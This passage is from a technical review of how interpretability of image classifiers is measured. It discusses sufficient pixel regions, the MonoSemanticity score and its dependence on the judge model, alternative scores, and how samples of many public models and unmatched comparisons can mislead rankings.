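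Trędowicz and colleagues found a similar dependence on the background, which suggests that a region that is sufficient against one background may not be sufficient on its own. Across ten images with their masks applied, the target class had an average probability of 93% with a blurred background and 68% with a grey one. For a picture of a coucal, a kind of bird, the probability fell from 100% to 26%.

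The fill may also affect some families more than others. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports that blacking out half the patches shifts ResNet-50's predictions towards a few classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". ViTs can avoid this by skipping the hidden patches, but the comparisons described here used filled pixels for all models.

The search method can matter even more. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, added pixels in the order given by three methods. On average across ResNet-50, MobileNet and Swin-T, ReX needed about 4% of the image and LIME needed 14%. Grad-CAM needed about 5% on ResNet-50 but 61% on Swin-T, which would suggest that Swin-T needs twelve times as much of the image. With ReX, Swin-T's average can't have been above about 13%, because the average across the three models was only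 about 4%.

The two ReX studies also give very different figures for ResNets. In the smaller study, ResNet-50 needed the fewest pixels of the three models, so it needed at most about 4% of the image. In the larger study, the ResNet-152s needed 14%. That gap is wider than the one between ResNet-152 and ConvNeXt.

### Small regions and human understanding

A small sufficient set can be a poor guide to what the model does with the full image. ReX requires only that the right class ranks first among 1,000, so the model's confidence can be very low. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet-50 recognises a washbasin with 60% confidence from the full photograph but 4% from the sufficient set. In another, adding a few pixels from the original photograph to a sufficient set for "ladybug" changes the prediction to a young newt. When Kelly and Chockler required sets to restore the original confidence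 and to be necessary for the prediction, the sets covered about 53% of the image on average.

Kelly and colleagues doubt that their smallest sets would make good explanations for people. They suggest that such sets may be a sign that a model has overfitted, or that it assigns classes even to very unnatural images. When their best models misclassified a grey fox as a hyena, the sets left out the black-tipped tail that a person would use to tell the animals apart.

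When a model needs only small regions of an image, people may also have to learn more rules to predict it. To predict Model B in the bird example, they have to know both of its pairs, and seeing only the head and wing wouldn't show them that the tail and feet work just as well.

In the survey of 835 models, units in GoogLeNet, the first Inception network, scored well above those in ConvNeXt-B. Kelly and colleagues found that later Inception networks needed the largest share of the image and ConvNeXt V2 among the smallest. These are different networks, but the contrast doesn't support treating a small sufficient region as a sign that a model is easy to understand.

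## How the judge model and the choice of models alter a ranking

The survey of 835 models used a single judge model, DreamSim, to determine which images look alike. A different judge or selection of models might have changed the ranking. Most of the evidence about judges comes from the MonoSemanticity score, a measure for sparse features.

### The MonoSemanticity score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) introduced the score to measure how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. The score weights every image in a test set by how strongly it activates the feature.

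1. Use the judge to turn each image into a vector, and compute the cosine similarity sₙₘ of every pair of images n and m.
2. Rescale the feature's activations to run from 0 to 1, and call the result aₙ.
3. Average the similarities over all pairs of different images, giving each pair the weight aₙaₘ.

In symbols,

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on two pictures of parrots, 0.5 on a picture of a ruler and 0 on everything else. The parrots have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler. The pair of parrots has a weight of 1, and each parrot-ruler pair has a weight of 0.5. The score is therefore (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.45, compared with 0.8 without the ruler.

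The paper prints the formula with N(N − 1), the number of pairs, as the denominator, which must be a mistake. With tens of thousands of test images, the parrot feature would then score practically zero, but the paper reports scores up to 1.00. It also describes the score as a weighted average, which requires dividing by the sum of the weights.

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement by showing people the 16 most activating images for each of two features and asking which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs. The majority agreed with the score in 56% of pairs when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and in over 90% when they differed by more than 0.8. The judge model was DINOv2, but CLIP predicted people's choices about equally well. The test is lenient because the question nearly restates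 the definition of the score. Participants didn't have to say what a feature responds to or predict its activation on a new image.

### The level that every feature starts from

If a feature is equally active on all images, its score is the average similarity of all pairs of images. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the score to models that represent places on Earth, calls this average the uniform level. The uniform level depends on the judge model and the test images but not on the feature.

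The table shows the average scores Pach's team found in the last layer of CLIP ViT-L. The sparse features come from an autoencoder with four times as many features as the layer has units.

| | DINOv2 as judge | CLIP ViT-B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Sparse features | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Gain, as a share of the room above the original units | 22% | 27% |

The same units score 0.01 with one judge and 0.48 with the other. The two judges' scores differ mostly in this starting level, and the gains above it are similar.

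With either judge, the original units have almost identical scores (a standard deviation of 0.0002 with DINOv2), probably because they are all at the uniform level. A unit in a transformer typically has some activation on every image, and the rescaling turns most of these values into moderate weights. Suppose a unit has a rescaled activation of 1 on ten pictures of koalas and 0.5 on 990 other images. The koala pairs carry less than 0.04% of the total weight, so they hardly affect the score, although anyone looking at the top ten images would call this a koala unit.

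The score therefore can't identify clear units with dense activations. Some of the advantage of sparse features over units comes from the formula, and the forced-choice task, which uses only the extremes, would not necessarily show that part. The study of Earth models also found that original dimensions and principal components score at the uniform level.

### Scoring a model in its own similarity space

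Different studies use different judge models. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) uses MetaCLIP to judge all its features. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses each model, including CLIP and a supervised ViT, to judge its own features.

In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) tested how the choice of judge affects a comparison between models. They trained six kinds of autoencoder on DINOv2 and on VideoMAE, a model that learns from unlabelled video, using 10,000 clips of hands handling objects. They then scored the features twice, once with each model as its own judge and once with CLIP judging both.

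| Model | Own similarity space | CLIP as judge |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | 0.969–0.974 | 0.675–0.681 |
| DINOv2 | 0.317–0.366 | 0.668–0.683 |

When judged in its own embedding space, VideoMAE appears to have almost perfect features and scores about 0.6 higher than DINOv2. The lead disappears when CLIP is the judge. VideoMAE probably gives nearly all clips similar vectors, in which case even a feature that fires at random would score close to 0.97.

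Dokme and Vishwanath conclude only that own-space scores can compare autoencoders trained on the same model but not autoencoders trained on different models, and they don't treat CLIP as a neutral judge. They describe the inability to compare across models as a limitation of Pach and colleagues' procedure. This is not quite fair because, as *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* points out, Pach's team used a different model as judge from the one they were explaining.

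The abstract makes the stronger claim that the two models' features are "equally monosemantic" under CLIP, but the tie at 0.68 is weak evidence for this. CLIP may rate any two clips of hands and objects as fairly similar. If the uniform level were, say, 0.6, neither model would be far above it, and the two could tie simply because CLIP can't tell good features from bad ones on these clips.

### Judges with crowded embeddings

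Some networks give all images vectors that point in roughly the same direction. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) measured this effect on a small version of ImageNet. The average similarity between two images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 (another image-text model) and 0.07 in a DINOv3 network with a ConvNeXt design. The paper then used each model to judge features from all three. CLIP gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest, whichever model the features came from.

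A simple model shows how crowding inflates the score. Suppose all image vectors share a common component, so that two unrelated images have a similarity of m. If t is the similarity of what remains after removing the common component, the measured similarity is

s = m + (1 − m)t.

For a set of images with t = 0.4, CLIP would give 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.71, BLIP2 0.60 and DINOv3 0.44. Computing (MS − m)/(1 − m) recovers 0.4 in each case. This correction is easy to compute, because m is the average similarity of the test images, but it removes only the common shift. Two judges may still give different results on whether a parrot looks more like a canary or a green leaf.

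Using one judge for all models, as the 835-model survey did, also removes differences in the starting level, but not a bias towards models that represent images as the judge does.

### A score without a judge

Filus and Pokuciński propose the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, which does not use an outside judge model. They represent each image by the set of sparse features active on it, counting a feature as active when it exceeds its average activation in training. The similarity of two images is the number of features active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. A feature's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

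A feature that responds to both bird and airplane wings scores lower than one that responds only to bird wings, because the pictures that activate it are less similar to each other. If one bird picture activates "wing", "beak", "feather" and "sky", and another activates "wing", "beak", "feather" and "branch", they share three of five distinct features, so their similarity is 0.6. An airplane picture that activates "wing", "metal" and "sky" shares two of five features with the first bird picture (0.4) and one of six with the second (0.17).

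The team compared the three models in 18 autoencoder configurations. When each model served as its own judge, CLIP came first in all 18. With the new score, the gaps shrank, but CLIP still came first in 13 and BLIP2 in the other five. Crowding therefore explains only part of the image-text models' lead over DINOv3, unless the new score has its own bias.

The score may well be biased, because it is higher for features that appear in consistent surroundings. A feature for the colour red would be active on fire engines, tomatoes and sunsets, which have few other features in common, so it would score badly even though anyone could understand it. The score also depends on what else the autoencoder has learned, which differs between models. In Colin and colleagues' click task, by contrast, people located the features of CLIP and DINOv3 equally well. However, that task used a ViT version of DINOv3,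 so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

The new score and the MonoSemanticity score rank DINOv3 features similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations. For CLIP, the correlation ranges from 0.22 to 0.90. The team also trained linear classifiers on the sparse features and removed the features most important for a class. Classifiers that used autoencoders with higher average scores tended to lose more accuracy on that class. For CLIP, the new score predicted this drop in accuracy better than the MonoSemanticity score (0.86 against 0.65 when removing four features). For DINOv3, whose vectors are hardly crowded, the older score was slightly better (0.89 against 0.88).

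### Testing the scores against labelled concepts

A useful score should at least distinguish a trained autoencoder from an untrained one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) applies this check using bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as "striped breast", and everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object.

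Their matching score searches for up to three features that together are active on the images with a given label and on no others. It measures the fit with F₁, which combines precision (the share of active images that have the label) and recall (the share of labelled images that are active):

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 100 images contain horses. One feature is active on 50 of them and on no other images, so its precision is 1, its recall 0.5 and its F₁ 0.67. A second feature is active on 40 of the remaining horse images and on 10 images without horses. If we count the images where either feature is active, precision and recall are both 0.9, so F₁ rises to 0.9. A concept that the autoencoder has split into several features can therefore still score well in the search.

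Another test uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change a bird's markings or remove an object from a scene. They checked the results partly by hand, leaving 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched features switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears. This helps catch features that match "sports ball" only because they respond to tennis courts.

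When the researchers replaced trained autoencoders with an untrained one or with random activations, the matching score dropped clearly and TAPAScore fell almost to zero, but the average MonoSemanticity score hardly changed on either dataset. The study of Earth models found a similar but less extreme result. Autoencoders with a frozen dictionary scored 83% to 87% as far above the uniform level as those with a learned one. Klindt and colleagues had also found that clusters looked interpretable even in an untrained network. A high MonoSemanticity score may therefore mainly mean that an autoencoder groups similar images together.

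Klotz's team acknowledges that the score was meant for single features, not for averages over a whole autoencoder. Ranking models requires such an average. The team's own measures share a weakness with Network Dissection, because a clear feature does not count if the dataset has no label for it. Larger dictionaries also match more labels by chance, so they subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

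The autoencoder can affect a comparison as much as the judge does. For the bird attributes, DINOv2's best matching scores were slightly higher than CLIP's with two types of autoencoder and lower with two others. In Pach's experiments on CLIP, allowing 50 active features per image instead of one lowered the average MonoSemanticity score from 0.37 to 0.07 and raised the share of variance that the autoencoder reproduced from 31% to 75%. If two models are compared using different autoencoder settings, the difference in their scores could easily come from the settings alone.

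### Why hundreds of models can be a small sample

Even a perfect judge model can't correct for an unrepresentative selection of models. Public libraries contain many variants of the same design that differ only in size, input resolution or a training detail. Each variant adds a point to the chart but little new evidence about the design.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If n models fall into families of m members each, and r is the correlation between the scores of two members of the same family, the average of all n scores is about as precise as an average of

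n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent models. With 300 models in families of ten and a correlation of 0.8, this is 300/8.2, or about 37.

Correlations lose precision in a similar way. If the 835 models in the MIS survey were independent, the 95% interval for their correlation of −0.54 between accuracy and interpretability would run from −0.59 to −0.49. If they provided only as much information as 40 independent models, it would run from −0.73 to −0.27. The correlation would still be negative, but its size would be uncertain.

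Confounding is the more serious problem, because adding more models with the same pattern doesn't reduce it and only makes a misleading difference look more certain. Vision transformers became common only after 2020, so most were trained with recent recipes, while many CNNs in public libraries still have weights from older ones. Newer transformers have also more often been trained on the larger version of ImageNet. If transformers score lower than CNNs in such a sample, the cause could be attention, the data, the recipe or something else that changed over the same years.

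### A trend that reverses when families are combined

Here are six invented models.

| Model | Accuracy | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| CNN 1 | 70% | 80 |
| CNN 2 | 74% | 82 |
| CNN 3 | 78% | 84 |
| Transformer 1 | 80% | 70 |
| Transformer 2 | 84% | 72 |
| Transformer 3 | 88% | 74 |

Within each family, the score rises by half a point for every point of accuracy, with a correlation of 1. Across all six models, the correlation is −0.63, and the best-fitting line falls by 0.55 points for every point of accuracy. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it arises because the transformers are more accurate but, for whatever reason, have lower scores. The combined chart alone would therefore wrongly suggest that improving accuracy reduces interpretability within a family.

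The negative correlation in the MIS survey could have arisen at least partly in this way. Comparing models only within the same family would help test this, but it would not explain why the families differ, since the invented transformers might have scored 70 to 74 because of their training data.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case from real measurements of 326 public classifiers. Among CNNs, models that better resisted adversarial attacks did worse on images with ordinary damage such as blur or compression, while among transformers they did better. Across the whole collection, the relationship was not statistically significant. The negative relationship among CNNs also disappeared when the analysis included only those trained on the larger ImageNet.

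The study also shows that some earlier papers contradicted each other largely because they tested different models. When the researchers repeated earlier analyses with sets of models similar to the original ones, they reproduced most of the findings that results from their full collection contradicted.

### Matched comparisons in 326 models

The usual remedy is to compare models that differ only in the property of interest. *Beyond Accuracy* does this by selecting subsets of its models. To study adversarial training, for example, it compares the standard and adversarially trained versions of 11 networks.

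Matching also makes a comparison more precise. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across architectures, and the scores of an architecture's two versions have a correlation of 0.8. With 12 unrelated models in each group, the standard error of the difference is 3 × √(2/12), or 1.2 points. With 12 matched pairs, it is 3 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)/12), or about 0.5 points. An unmatched comparison would need about 60 models in each group to reach the same standard error.

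Two of the study's nine traits concern what a model uses in an image. **Object focus** measures how little a model relies on the background. It is 1 minus the drop in accuracy when objects appear on backgrounds from random classes instead of their own class, so a fall from 85% to 78% gives 0.93. **Shape bias** is measured on pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. It is the share of decisions that follow the shape, among those that follow either shape or texture.

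| Change | Models in each group | Accuracy | Object focus | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs: standard to larger ImageNet | 14 | 0.82 to 0.84 | 0.93 to 0.95 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Transformers: standard to larger ImageNet | 16 | 0.81 to 0.84 | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.39 to 0.42 |
| Standard to adversarial training | 11 | 0.82 to 0.74 | 0.94 to 0.93 | 0.29 to 0.72 |
| Supervised to self-supervised, training only the head | 13 | 0.81 to 0.75 | 0.93 to 0.88 | 0.34 to 0.40 |
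| Supervised to self-supervised, fine-tuning the whole network | 25 | 0.81 to 0.84 | 0.93 to 0.95 | 0.38 to 0.39 |
| Supervised to image-text | 24 | 0.81 to 0.74 | 0.93 to 0.93 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
| CNN to transformer | 46 | 0.81 to 0.81 | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Standard to B-cos | 12 | 0.77 to 0.75 | 0.93 to 0.90 | 0.27 to 0.27 |

Training recipe clearly matters more than architecture for shape bias. Adversarial training raises it by 0.43 and image-text training by 0.21, while the difference between CNNs and transformers is 0.03 and isn't significant even at the study's loosest threshold (p < 0.2). Differences in object focus are small. The largest comes from self-supervised training when only the head is trained on labels, but its sign reverses when the whole network is fine-tuned. Claims about "self-supervised models" therefore need to specify how the models were trained to classify.

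The training recipe doesn't always have the largest effect. Transformers keep a larger share of their accuracy than CNNs on damaged images (0.69 against 0.62), and changing to a B-cos design lowers this share from 0.58 to 0.26. The comparison between CNNs and transformers also averages over many designs, which could hide larger differences between particular models.

Some of the models are only loosely matched. No CNN has an exact transformer counterpart, so the researchers excluded CNNs from before 2020 and balanced the two groups by training setup and number of weights. They advise caution with this comparison because it is less controlled than the others. The image-text models differ from their supervised counterparts in data, objective and classification method, and the self-supervised models often had more pretraining data. The comparisons can include only models with a public counterpart,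 which leaves 11 networks for adversarial training.

Training every combination of architecture and recipe from scratch would give a clearer answer, but it would take a long time. Hesse and colleagues estimate that retraining their 326 models on one other dataset would take 136 days, even at ten hours per model. Smaller matched sets are more practical, such as the pairs of ViTs that had the same architecture but different training recipes and produced opposite patch-decoding maps.

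The study also combines its nine traits into one ranking by expressing each trait in standard deviations from the average model and taking a weighted mean. EVA-02 base comes first, ViT-B/16 is 124th and ResNet-50 is 214th. To check how much the ranking depends on the sample, the researchers recalculated the averages and standard deviations from five random sets of 100 models. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.97. This suggests that the sample is large enough, but it doesn't test the effect of its composition, since a random subset has roughly the same mix of families and recipes as the whole. Doubling the weight of class balance (how evenly a model performs across classes) also changes the ranking, with Hiera, a different family of transformers, taking most of the top places.

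The researchers left interpretability out of the nine traits because any score would depend on an explanation method that may suit some networks better than others. Object focus and shape bias are poor substitutes for interpretability. B-cos networks rely slightly more on the background than their standard counterparts, although their built-in attribution maps localise objects far better than ordinary maps. Adversarial training more than doubles shape bias, but it brought no comparable gain in the nine-model human study when people saw example photographs.
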